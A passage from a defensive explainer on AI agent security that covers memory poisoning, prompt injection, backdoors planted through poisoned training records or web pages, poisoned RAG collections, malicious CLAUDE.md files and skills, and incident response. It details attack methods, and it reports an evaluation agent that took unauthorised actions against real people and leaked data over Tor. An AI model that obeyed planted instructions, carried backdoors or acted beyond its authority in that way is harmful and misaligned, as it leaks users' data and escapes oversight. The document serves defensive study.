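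Yang and colleagues left recalled notes out of the record sent to the memory system so that it wouldn't save them again. Systems that don't do this could produce more copies of a poisoned note. Bedrock's default summary prompt, which Unit 42 reproduces, includes the agent's earlier summaries as background, so a poisoned instruction in one summary could be copied into the next, although Unit 42's attack didn't rely on this.

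A poison can also sit in a record that a harmless entry links to. In one Memora run, the agent's search found only genuine facts, but one of them was linked to the full record of the attack session. Memora added that record, including the hostile text, to the context. Deleting every suspicious fact from the list would not have removed that text.

MemoryTrap's installer overwrote every project's notes, added a script that put text into the context before each request, and changed the user's startup settings so that memory would turn back on if disabled. A developer who deleted one bad note, or even turned memory off, would still have had a compromised agent.

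Lineage tracking is meant to find the copies. If the software records which entries were in the context whenever it wrote a new one, it can start from the poisoned entry m and collect everything that may derive from it:

S₀ = {m}

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {e : R(e) ∩ Sₙ ≠ ∅}

R(e) is the set of entries the agent had recalled when it wrote e. The software repeats the second step until the set stops growing, then quarantines everything in it.

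This rule catches everything that spread through recall, but it can quarantine far too much. In A-MEM, the agent recalled refined poison in 93% of later tasks, so the rule would quarantine almost every note written after the attack, even though most would be harmless. To keep the harmless notes, someone would have to check which notes repeat the attacker's claim, and a reworded claim can be as hard to spot as it was when the agent first saved it.

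Rollback avoids that judgement by restoring a copy of the memory from before the attack. If the company traced the leak of 24 March to the email of 3 March, it could restore the notes from 2 March. But it would lose three weeks of genuine notes, including new order-number formats and changes of address.

The company could recover many of the lost notes by rerunning the memory system on the records of the later sessions. It would leave out the hostile email and any session in which the agent followed the false preference, since those records also contain the copying. The rebuilt notes might not match the old ones exactly, because a language model writes them.

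No one yet knows how well lineage tracking and rollback work in practice. In his interview with Help Net Security, the Cisco researcher Habler recommends quarantining corrupted data quickly but gives no measurements. Yang and colleagues tested no defences. Sunil and colleagues built a routine for removing old, untrusted entries, but in the GPT-4o-mini run it had nothing to remove.

Both methods also depend on records that the company must start keeping before an attack. Unit 42 says Bedrock can log every prompt and response and trace how an agent used its memory. Bedrock can also keep memories for up to 365 days, so if the company deleted its session logs after 30 days, it could find a poisoned note several months old and be unable to tell which email it came from or what the agent had since based on it.

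## Where one kind of attack turns into another

The session records that help a company clean up after an attack can also serve as training material. If an agent followed a hostile instruction in one of those sessions, a developer who trains a new model on the record may teach that model to do the same, which turns the prompt injection into data poisoning.

### From a hostile web page to a model's weights

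Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly let a powerful "teacher" model work through tasks alone and then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on the records. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, show how an attacker could exploit this without touching the training set. They call the attack environment poisoning. It has four steps:

1. The attacker puts a hostile instruction in a web page or a tool's output.
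2. The teacher reads the instruction while collecting examples and follows it, as in any indirect prompt injection.
3. The developer adds the record of that session to the fine-tuning data as an example of good work.
4. The student learns to take the same harmful action when it meets that text.

In the notation used earlier for the invoice agent, the developer's next training run is:

D′ = D ∪ {τ₁, …, τₜ}

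θ′ = Train(D′)

D′ is the old training data plus the session records, and θ′ is the new model's weights. The attacker changed only one observation, oₜ, but the record τₜ contains both that observation and the teacher's response to it. An agent's memory update U uses the same kind of record, so one malicious page could alter the agent's notes, the next model's weights, or both.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* notes that poisoning a model after pretraining normally requires access to a later part of the training process. Here, the attacker only needs to control a page that the teacher model visits.

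Boisvert and colleagues tested the attack on two widely used benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline, using tools to look up and change orders. In WebArena, it operates websites. An attack succeeded if the agent sent the user's data or a description of the user's goal to the attacker's server.

For τ-Bench, the team put the hostile instruction in the output of what looked like a compliance-logging tool. The teacher produced 4,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. After fine-tuning on all 4,000, a 7-billion-parameter student model leaked data in every test task. For WebArena, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples were poisoned, and the student leaked data in 91.65% of tasks. The WebArena examples had already passed two automated checks. One language model had inferred a goal for each record, and another had discarded records that made little sense for their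 goal.

Fine-tuning raised the share of τ-Bench tasks the students completed from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a developer who measured only performance would have seen an improvement and no sign of the poisoning.

In these tests, the trigger was the hostile instruction, which the team placed in the students' context again. The same text had already worked on the students in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks before fine-tuning, so training made an existing attack far more reliable. Anyone who read the context afterwards would still find an instruction in it, unlike with the backdoor in the earlier invoice example.

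### Poisoned examples and poisoned base models

Boisvert and colleagues also tested two better-known routes, in which the attacker supplies either the training examples or the model the developer starts from. The triggers in these tests did look harmless, and one was a privacy notice with a reference number.

| What the attacker controls | Benchmark | Poison | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
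| Training examples | τ-Bench | 100 examples, added to 4,000 clean ones | 97.1% |
| Training examples | WebArena | 454 examples, about 1% of the data | 99.1% |
| The base model | τ-Bench | 50% of the data behind the base model | Above 90% after clean fine-tuning |
| The base model | WebArena | 25% of the data behind the base model | 100% after clean fine-tuning |
| A tool the teacher uses | τ-Bench | 200 of 4,000 examples | 100% |
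| Pages the teacher visits | WebArena | 1,242 of about 54,000 examples | 91.7% |

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 produced leaks in only 1% of tasks, but 100 produced them in 97%. A few hundred examples were also enough on WebArena, similar to what Souly and colleagues found for pretraining. The trigger's wording also mattered. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, a natural-sounding trigger worked in 98.2% of tasks, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length worked in 8.4%.

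The base-model results show that fine-tuning on clean data is a poor way to remove a backdoor, even when the clean data comes from the same source the attacker poisoned. But the starting models were trained on far more poisoned data than the others in the table, which may have made their backdoors unusually durable.

Reinforcement learning didn't stop the leaks either. The team took a model trained with 5% poisoned data and rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but its leak rate stayed at nearly 100%. The training tasks never contained the trigger, and the reward measured only whether the agent finished the job, which it can do while leaking data.

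### Why screening missed so much

The team ran four guardrail models, which flag unsafe content, over the training data from the environment-poisoning tests. AprielGuard caught 69.3% of the poisoned examples on WebArena without flagging any good ones, but it caught only 9.7% on τ-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most on τ-Bench, 20.8%, but it also flagged half of the good examples there, because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. The other two models caught nothing on either benchmark.

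AprielGuard's screening would leave about 380 poisoned WebArena examples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough, since 225 examples produced some leaks in their direct-poisoning test. The comparison is loose, because 225 was the minimum that produced any leaks, and that test used a different trigger and dataset. Their argument is stronger for τ-Bench. The best screening would leave 158 poisoned examples there, and 100 had produced a 97% leak rate, although again with a different trigger.

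Watch the Weights, a detector tested on the backdoored base models, compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions in which they changed, and flags inputs that activate those directions unusually strongly. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena tasks, so its alarms were almost useless for telling attacks from harmless tasks. It was calibrated on data that differed from the test tasks, which a real developer might also have to use. Better-matched data might make it more useful.

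The two guardrails tested on the finished agents did little. LlamaFirewall, the better of the two, lowered the leak rate under environment poisoning from 91.65% to 84.55% on WebArena and made no difference on τ-Bench. Boisvert and colleagues attribute such failures to checking inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending customer data to a server can be normal in one task and theft in another, so a check needs to cover the whole session and what the user asked for.

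The best place to break this chain is the teacher's session. If the teacher can't send data to unknown servers, it can't produce a successful demonstration of doing so. The software should also discard any record that contains a blocked call, because a student could learn from the attempt. Both measures are ordinary defences against prompt injection, used here to protect a training set. The team that collects the training examples is responsible for them, though it may not think of itself as running a deployed agent. Unless the invoicing company trains its own student, it can only ask its model supplier whether such limits exist.

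The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from direct to "environment-mediated" poisoning. It also points to public repositories of agent records as an entry point for attackers. A developer who downloads such records never saw the teacher's session and has to trust whoever ran it.

### A poisoned document collection

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from a searchable document collection. They added a few false texts to the collection. Each text had to come up in the search for a chosen question and lead the model to give the attacker's answer. In one dataset of about 2.7 million genuine texts, the attack succeeded for 97% of the chosen questions with five false texts per question.

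Zou and colleagues distinguish the attack from data poisoning because the attacker changes the collection, not the model's weights. They also distinguish it from prompt injection because the planted text has to be retrieved by a search first and can work by stating a falsehood rather than giving an instruction. The text can do harm even if the model doesn't rely on its claims, because a planted document can push genuine evidence out of the search results (*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, 2026).

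The original attack works much less well on more realistic systems, which usually cut documents into short passages and use a second model to reorder the search results. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, found that these two steps reduced its success rate from 88.2% to 13.3% with GPT-4o. Their own attack, designed for such systems, succeeded 92.2% of the time, and 69.0% of the time against TrustRAG, a defence that filters suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between them. *Confundo* (2026) warns that testing with the older attacks may give companies a false sense of security.

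The model makes a difference too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested an attack in 15 scenarios, and it worked in seven with GPT-5.3 and 14 with Llama 4, though 15 scenarios are too few for a precise comparison of models. The attack needed two planted documents to come up in the same search, which happened 38% of the time when the software searched by embeddings alone and never with a hybrid search.

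A defence can also cause errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same 100 questions with and without the TrustRAG defence, with one poisoned passage planted for each question. TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read those responses, they confirmed that 16 of the removals were real improvements and six of the introductions were real failures. In the other 14 new cases, the model had mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. A simpler defence, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence, raised the share of responses that endorsed the attacker's answer from 35% to 61%.

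In tests, a detector that looks for unusual search scores stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when one of the five retrieved passages was poisoned, but none when all five were. An attacker who can add one document can often add more, so a detector that relies on poisoned passages having unusual scores is a weak safeguard.

These experiments mostly involved answering questions, but the invoice agent could act on a false contract term, for example by sending invoices to the wrong place. If the agent then saved the term in its notes, the attack would become memory poisoning, and correcting the collection would not remove the false note.

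Approval of new documents is the control that breaks this chain, and whoever runs the collection is responsible for it. At the invoicing company, that might be the contracts department, which would need to know that adding a file can change what the agent does. If the company copies documents from public sites, it can't approve each author, but it can choose the sites and review changes before they become searchable.

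### Instruction files and skills

Coding agents load instruction files when they start work on a project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Cursor has a similar file called .cursorrules. To the model, such a file resembles memory because it is present in every session and appears to come from the user's side. But it reaches the user's computer the way software does, often as part of a project that someone else wrote.

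Attackers have already tried to use this. The Hacker News (2026) reports on TrapDoor, a campaign that the security company Socket analysed in May 2026. It involved more than 34 malicious packages, in over 384 versions, on three public registries from which programmers download code. The packages stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Several also planted CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules files with hidden instructions for AI assistants to run a "security scan" that found secrets and sent them to the attacker.

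The same campaign tried a second route that required no malware on the victim's machine. The attackers proposed changes that would have added such instruction files to well-known open-source AI projects, including LangChain and Langflow. Socket thinks they were testing whether the files could get in through the normal process for outside contributions. The Hacker News doesn't report that any project accepted one, or that any assistant followed the instructions.

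A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular job. It serves the same purpose as a procedure the agent writes for itself, but a stranger wrote it. Levi, a researcher writing on a personal blog, reports finding nine malicious skills by a single author on the marketplace ClawdHub in February 2026. Together they had about 6,880 downloads. The count comes from Levi alone, and a download doesn't mean an agent ever used the skill.

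According to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, malicious skills can get around limits that the programming language or an isolated environment often places on conventional malware. They do this through the agent's own reading of natural language, since the agent already has permission to act. A scanner that looks only for harmful code could therefore pass a skill whose harmful instructions are written in English.

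In these cases, the attacker alters a file that the agent trusts as an instruction. A check on the agent's memory writes wouldn't detect the change, because an installer or a programmer, not the agent, put the file there. The control has to come earlier, when someone installs the package or accepts the contribution. Project maintainers and the company's software engineers are responsible for that step. They already review changes to code, and they need to review changes to instruction files with the same suspicion. For skills, the marketplace could also check what it publishes, but a company that lets employees install skills freely can't check them itself before they are installed.

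### When an agent's own records become training data

Suppose the invoicing company fine-tunes a cheaper model on a year of its agent's session records. For part of that year, a false preference in the agent's notes led it to copy invoices to an outside address. The customers still received their invoices, so the records look like successful work. If the new model learns from those records to copy invoices to that address, deleting the false preference will no longer stop the leak.

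The number of bad records could easily be large enough to matter. In one of the MemoryDojo tests, a stored poison affected 5.3% of later tasks. At that rate, 4,000 session records would include about 212 bad ones, close to the 200 that Boisvert and colleagues used. But all of their bad examples shared a trigger, while the invoicing company's might share only the recalled note, which some systems leave out of the record. The new model might then learn to leak only when given such a note, or leak unpredictably, or learn nothing harmful.

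Parts of this chain have happened. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 through conversations it learned from directly. Boisvert and colleagues showed in the laboratory that one agent's records can carry an attack into another model's weights, but those records came from a teacher agent collecting examples, and the poison came from web pages and tool outputs. Neither case shows whether a false memory from ordinary office use would remain after records are selected for training and change a later model.

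Before training a model on an agent's past sessions, a company should remove those in which the agent read content now known to be hostile, recalled a note derived from it, or sent data to a recipient that no authorised person had approved. The team that prepares the training data is responsible for this step, but it depends on the security team to report which sessions an attack affected. If the company's supplier trains on customers' conversations, the supplier is responsible for the filtering, and the company's main control is to refuse permission to use its conversations.

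### Three labels for the stages of one attack

The three-way division still holds in these cases. In environment poisoning, the attacker's text is a prompt injection when the teacher reads it, and the resulting record becomes poisoned data when the developer adds it to the training set. The two stages need different repairs. Removing the hostile page protects teachers that would have visited it later, but it does not fix a student that has already learned from the records.

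The cases show that an attack can change category as it unfolds. Training on the session record is another way for a prompt injection to outlast its session. This partly supports the broader single-failure view, because the harm depends on a series of decisions to trust the same text. One control is still not enough, because different teams make those decisions, possibly months apart.

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification that allows for this. It reviews 98 sources and identifies 284 distinct attacks. It assigns each attack one class, based on the mechanism the attack can't work without, and separately records where the attack enters, what activates it and how it persists. Under these rules, environment poisoning would probably count as a backdoor, with a web page or tool output as its point of entry. A security team that recorded only the class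 would look for the problem in the model and could miss the page or tool output that caused it.

Labels also mislead when researchers apply them to the wrong stage. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tests a detector that looks for unusual patterns in an agent's actions. In some tests, Sanna replaced the agent's tools with compromised versions. In the others, meant to simulate "data poisoning", Sanna put three to five malicious examples in the agent's system context. Across both attacks, the detector was 92.7% accurate on the model it had learned from and 49.2% accurate on other models, no better than chance. Neither attack changed the model's weights, so these figures don't show how well the detector would recognise a backdoor introduced by training.

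An investigator who finds hostile text should trace where else it went. If the invoicing company finds a hostile email in its records from 3 March, it should check whether the agent saved a note from that session, whether anyone copied the text into a shared collection or an instruction file, and whether any model has since been trained on the record.

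## Which control answers which failure

A control that stops one of the three attacks may do nothing about another. The table below rates the main controls for an agent like the invoicing company's. "Prevents" means a control can keep the attack from succeeding, though few do so every time. "Limits damage" means the agent may still go wrong but can do less harm.

| Control | Data poisoning | Prompt injection | Memory poisoning |
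|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and filtering training data | Prevents: keeps some poisoned examples out | Does nothing: the email arrives after training | Does nothing: the agent writes the note after training |
| Training the model to resist hostile instructions | Does nothing: a trigger needn't contain an instruction | Prevents: the model ignores most hostile commands | Prevents: the model saves and follows fewer commands, but still accepts false facts |
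| Input detector | Does nothing: a trigger can be an ordinary phrase | Detects: finds many commands in incoming text | Detects: finds some hostile text but misses many false facts |
| Planning before the agent reads outside text, as in CaMeL | Limits damage: a trigger in an invoice doesn't reach the planner | Prevents: an email can't add a step to the plan | Limits damage: only if the design treats notes as untrusted |
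| Checks on memory writes | Does nothing: the weights stay the same | Does nothing: the email can act before the agent saves anything | Prevents: keeps some poisoned entries out |
| Wiping memory or restoring an earlier copy | Does nothing: the backdoor is in the weights | Does nothing: the email is still in the mailbox | Helps recovery: removes the false note, along with genuine ones |
| Retraining or replacing the model | Helps recovery: removes the backdoor if the new model is clean | Does nothing: the email remains, and the new model may follow it | Does nothing: the new model reads the same notes |
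| Minimal permissions | Limits damage: the model has fewer tools to misuse | Limits damage: the email can't use tools the agent lacks | Limits damage: nor can the note |
| Limits on outbound traffic | Limits damage: block the attacker's address | Limits damage: block it in this session | Limits damage: block it in every later session |
| Approval of consequential steps | Limits damage: a person can refuse the extra copy | Limits damage: same reason | Limits damage: same reason |
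| Logs | Helps recovery: preserve the trigger for the supplier | Detects: show the hostile text and failed tool calls | Helps recovery: show which session wrote the note |

Wiping an agent's memory doesn't remove a backdoor, though it can appear to. If one of the agent's notes contained the trigger phrase, deleting the notes would stop the leaks until the phrase appeared again in an invoice.

Retraining can be equally misleading when the poison is in a store that the agents read from. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents put customer numbers into board reports, against company rules, because someone uploaded a fake compliance policy to their shared document store. The company retrains the model and the problem seems to go away, but in the next reporting cycle the agents retrieve the policy and the numbers return.

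CaMeL helps against backdoors as a side effect. The separation that stops hostile emails from reaching the planner also stops a backdoor trigger in an email or invoice. It wouldn't help if the manager's own request contained the trigger.

To protect memory, such designs need source labels that last beyond one session. Ahad and colleagues tested FIDES, which labels data by trust and secrecy, on documents that agents saved in one session and retrieved in the next. The label disappeared in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Storing the label with the document blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

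### Controls on what the agent does

Permissions, outbound limits and approvals work against all three attacks because the invoice leaks only if two things happen:

P(leak) = P(agent attempts it) × P(software carries it out | attempt)

The chance that an agent attempts a harmful action depends on its weights, the notes it recalls and the emails it reads, any of which an attacker may have changed. Rules in ordinary software can still block the action, because planted text can't rewrite them. But the rules must get their facts from somewhere other than the model. A rule that allows an email whenever the model describes the recipient as a customer offers no protection.

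Minimal permissions means giving the agent only the tools and data its job requires. Instead of a general mail tool, the company could give its agent a tool that accepts only a customer number and a month. The software would look up the billing address, so the agent could not name another recipient. The agent should also have no permission to edit billing addresses, or an attacker could get it to change the address and then send the invoice. This is less flexible, because an employee would have to send the occasional copy to an auditor by hand.

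Limits on outbound traffic restrict where data can go, whether by email, web request or any other route. The company could keep a list of approved destinations and block everything else. A cruder rule that treats every outside recipient as suspicious would be unusable for an agent that writes to customers all day. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested a check on recipient details that flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses. When combined with a check for memory use before sending, it still flagged 45%. Even a good list misses a leak to an approved address, for example when the attacker is a real customer who wants to see a competitor's prices.

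Unusual traffic can also reveal a problem nobody was looking for. *Not an Isolated Case* (Pignati, 2026), written for the security company NeuralTrust, summarises an incident at the UK AI Security Institute. On 28 July 2026, the institute noticed data leaving a research system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had traced it to an agent in a routine cybersecurity evaluation. The agent had already spent days taking unauthorised action against real people and organisations, so detection alone came too late to prevent those actions.

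Approval requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. It works best for a few consequential steps, such as adding a new recipient or changing bank details. At 40 invoices a day and a minute each, approving everything would take 40 minutes a day. As with memory entries, the approval screen should show the exact details, in this case the recipient and attachments from the tool call. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that approval can fail if the agent gives a misleading reason or splits a dangerous action into several steps that look harmless. For example, someone might approve adding a contact in the morning and, in the afternoon, a routine mailing to all contacts, including the new one.

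### What the logs must contain

The company needs logs to find the cause of a leak, although they don't stop one while it is happening. The logs need to include everything that entered the agent's context. A log of only the agent's tool calls is incomplete, because the software around the model often inserts memories without a tool call.

Leong measured this gap in attacks on GPT-4.1. When the agent had to use a tool to recall the poison, all 80 successful attacks left a record of a recall followed by an email. When the software inserted the poison itself, none of the 141 successful attacks left that record. Leong points out that existing logging standards have a separate record type for memory retrieval, so a company can close the gap with existing tools.

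Even a complete log isn't enough to distinguish an attack from ordinary work. Across 13 models, 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions showed the same pattern as an attack, in which the agent recalled something and then sent an email. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than one in 25 alarms based on this pattern would be genuine. The pattern is useful for reconstructing an incident but a poor basis for automatic alarms.

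Full logs also contain customers' names, prices and payment details, so the company has to restrict who can read them. It also has to decide how long to keep them, weighing privacy against the chance that someone discovers a poisoned note months later.

### Harm without a forbidden action

Controls on an agent's actions don't catch bad advice that a person then follows. In Microsoft's hypothetical case, the assistant just answers a finance chief's question. The finance chief then signs a contract based on the poisoned recommendation, using permissions the assistant never had.

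Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and provide references, which may expose the source. Ahad and colleagues found that the model's reasoning cited the planted document as an authority in 59 of 65 successful attacks. But the citation may make the advice more convincing to a reader who doesn't know the document is fake. For large decisions, someone should check the facts against a source the agent didn't supply.

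The controls can also miss a harmful value inside a permitted action. For example, an invoice sent to the right customer with a discount nobody agreed to would pass every check on recipients. The company would need a separate check on amounts, such as comparing them with the order database.

These controls also help when there is no attacker. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a joint evaluation of data leaks in routine use, after an earlier international exercise had shown that agents can mishandle sensitive data because they misjudge how sensitive it is or who will see it. A fixed list of recipients stops that kind of leak too.

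### Agent Memory Guard

Companies can check an agent's memory with Agent Memory Guard, free software from an OWASP project. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes it as the reference implementation for ASI06, OWASP's entry on memory poisoning. The software sits between the agent and its memory store and inspects every read and write for typical injection phrases, secrets and personal data, changes to protected entries, and entries of unusual size. It also keeps fingerprints of entries that should never change. It then allows, edits, quarantines or blocks each entry according to the company's own rules.

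OWASP's documentation also describes a check for memory entries that change unusually fast. The software records each decision and can save copies of the memory, so it helps with recovery as well as prevention.

On the project's benchmark, the software caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless entries. With so few harmless entries, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. Two of the misses were access tokens slightly longer than the detector was designed to recognize, and the third was a large block of data just under the size limit.

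The benchmark's attacks fall into four groups: injection phrases, changes to protected entries, leaked secrets and oversized entries. None covers a plausible false fact, such as a note that a customer's accounts office has moved.

Protected entries are more promising for the invoicing company, which could store billing recipients under names that the agent can't overwrite. The check depends on which entry would change, not on the wording, so an attacker who knows the rule can't get around it by rephrasing. The agent could still save the false preference somewhere else.

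No independent test of the software seems to have appeared. Its creator, Vaishnavi Gudur, selected the 40 attacks by hand and told Help Net Security that the current detectors are "a first layer". Tests with attackers who know the rules were planned but had not yet been run. A later project post, also titled *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, reports a 94.2% detection rate on a benchmark called AgentThreatBench, but Gudur developed both the tool and the benchmark, according to *How I Built an OWASP Memory Guard for AI Agents (ASI06)*. The benchmark is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, whose *AgentThreatBench* page describes it as a measure of how well agents resist attacks while doing useful work. Its inclusion there is not an independent test of the guard.

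### Preserving the evidence

Suppose the invoicing company learns on 24 March that a copy of an invoice went to an outside address that morning. It should first cut off the agent's access to mail and block the address, without deleting anything. The agent should also stop working on the live memory, because every new session could rewrite the notes. Someone then saves:

- the full record of the session, including the system prompt, the recalled notes and the results of tool calls
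- the memory store and any earlier copies of it
- the emails, documents and instruction files that the agent could have read
- the exact version and settings of the model and the surrounding software

Delay can destroy evidence. Microsoft's searches for suspicious assistant links, for instance, reach back at most 30 days in its raw event data.

An agent's logs can lead investigators to the wrong cause. Ahad and colleagues tested three published methods for finding the source of an agent's failure on 64 leaks caused by planted documents. One method attributed the leak to the model in all 64 cases, another did so in half, and the third was inconclusive. The logs contained forbidden output, no security alarms and a document that looked like company policy, so a faulty model seemed the most likely explanation. A note about forwarding invoices to a stranger would be easier to spot than such a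 document, but a false change of address might not be.

### Replaying the task

Rerunning the task and changing one thing at a time is more reliable. The investigators do this in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where the mail tool records messages without sending them. Each run starts from the same saved memory and uses the saved tool results, because a live web page may have changed since the leak.

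| Replay | If the leak stops | If the leak continues | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | The sandbox may lack the cause | The replay is suitable for testing | A rare leak may not recur in a few runs |
| Memory off | A note probably caused it | The cause is probably the day's input or the weights | A note may have held a backdoor's trigger, or stored text may still get in another way |
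| Suspect input removed | The input held an instruction or a trigger | The cause is probably a note, other input or the weights | A second cause may be enough on its own |
| Another model | The first model may have a backdoor | The cause is probably in the notes or the input | The new model may resist the injection, or share the backdoor |

Removing the agent's recall tool is not enough to turn its memory off. When Leong removed the tool, the attack stopped on eight of nine models, but the ninth still accessed stored memory by another route. The investigators should check the full context of each run to confirm that it contains no stored text.

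Random variation is a further problem, because a model can respond differently to identical input. If the unchanged task leaks in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n runs are all clean by luck is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a leak occurs in 30% of runs, one clean run is very weak evidence, since it would happen 70% of the time anyway. The chance of seeing only clean runs falls below 5% after nine runs, or after 59 if the leak occurs in 5% of runs. Ahad and colleagues take a majority vote over repeated runs to handle variation, which suits leaks that happen most of the time. A vote over five runs would detect a leak with a 30% rate only about 16% of the time, so investigators should compare leak rates instead.

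When a leak has two possible causes, removing one at a time can miss both. Suppose the hostile email from 3 March is still in the mailbox, the agent opened it again on 24 March, and the false preference is in its notes. If the email and the preference can each cause the leak alone, removing only one won't stop it. The investigators therefore need to test all four combinations of memory on or off and email present or absent. If the leak stops only when both are removed, either one is enough to cause it. If removing either one stops the leak, it needs both, as it would if a note told the agent to follow a certain sender's instructions.

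Tests can miss a backdoor if the input doesn't contain its trigger. Investigators who shorten the invoice to save time may cut the trigger phrase. If removing an email stops the leak, the email may have contained only a trigger rather than an injected instruction, so they should read it and restore it one part at a time. If a harmless phrase brings the leak back with memory off, and the same phrase doesn't cause a leak in an unrelated model, a backdoor is the most likely cause.

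If a leak recurs after the agent's model is replaced, that is evidence against a backdoor in the original model. A leak that stops is weaker evidence for a backdoor, because the new model may have happened not to follow the poisoned note in memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in 24 combinations with different agents and memory systems. Once the poison was in memory, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 48% to 74% of cases, depending on the combination, so a replacement model will often follow the same note. The replacement should come from a different developer, since models built on the same base can share a backdoor.

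In the invoicing company's tests, the agent might leak in 12 of 20 runs of the unchanged task, 11 of 20 without the day's mail, and none with memory off. A second model might leak in eight of 20 runs with the notes and none without them. Together, these results would point strongly to the notes as the cause.

To find the planted entry, the investigators can use Ahad and colleagues' procedure, which removes one entry at a time, starting with the most frequently retrieved, and reruns the task. It identified the planted entry in 21 of 24 cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. The procedure couldn't be tested on a 25th case because the harm didn't recur. In the three failures, one model kept producing patient identifiers after the planted entry was removed, apparently because it had picked up the vocabulary from other clinical records in the store.

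The procedure would also fail if the store held two copies of the false preference, because removing either one would leave the other. It can be slow too, since testing 200 notes with 20 runs each takes 4,000 runs. But if the log shows that the agent recalled only five notes on 24 March, only those need testing, which takes 100 runs.

If the agent still leaks with memory off, with the suspect email removed and on several unrelated models, none of these tests points to an attack. The agent may have misunderstood ambiguous instructions from the company itself.

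### Recovery for each finding

| Finding | Recovery | Who does it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Switch models; send the session record to the supplier, who removes the backdoor or retrains | The company's engineers and the model supplier | Testing the agent again on a new model; for the supplier, possibly a new training run |
| Prompt injection | Quarantine the email in every mailbox; check which other sessions read it | The mail administrator and the security team | Staff time, and any legitimate mail caught in the search |
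| Poisoned memory | Quarantine the note and everything derived from it, or restore an earlier copy | Whoever runs the memory system | Loss of genuine notes, or the work of rebuilding them |
| Two causes | Repair both before reconnecting the mail tool | All the teams involved | The combined cost, and a longer interruption |
| No attack | Clarify the instructions and narrow the permissions | The team that configures the agent | A less flexible agent |

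The company also has to find out which customers' invoices leaked, tell those customers where the law or a contract requires it, and replace any passwords or keys that the agent could have exposed. These steps are the same whatever the cause, so the company can start them at once.

An agent that removes poison from its memory may also damage genuine memories. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues asked each poisoned agent to repair its memory, without saying what was wrong. The agents removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of cases, but did so while keeping every genuine memory the test required in only 56.1%. A company that checked only whether the poison was gone would overestimate how often the repair had worked.

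The results also varied widely between agents. With the A-MEM memory system, OpenClaw agents made a clean repair in 88% to 93% of cases, and HERMES agents in 21% to 49%. Each case ran only once per combination, so small differences mean little, but this one is large. An investigator who already knows which note is false should do better than an agent that has to guess, but it is still sensible to try the repair on a copy first and compare the notes before and after.

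Deletion isn't always the right repair. In one example from MemSecBench, a supplier's document contains a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date and in July sends money to an old account. The payment rule has to be removed, but the supplier's other preferences in the same notes are still valid. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, records every write so that staff can trace a poisoned entry to the call that created it. Its recovery tool deletes planted entries, but if one is mixed with a trusted memory, the tool sets it aside for a person to review.

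Copies in other notes and routines need attention too. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which an agent repeatedly built new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill built from them, directly or indirectly, restored more, but not all of it. Lin and colleagues also note that restoring an old copy of the memory can conflict with a later request to erase data. If a customer asked the company on 10 March to delete its details, restoring the copy from 2 March would bring them back.

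Before reconnecting the mail tool, the company should rerun the replay that reproduced the leak, as many times as before. It can then keep the case as a test for every new model, prompt or memory system. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project, is meant for this kind of testing and covers insecure memory handling and unauthorised outbound actions.

Published research covers recovery much less than prevention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues found in 98 sources, 247 aim to prevent attacks and 48 to contain the damage. Only 14 repair a compromised system, and two support the wider response after an incident.
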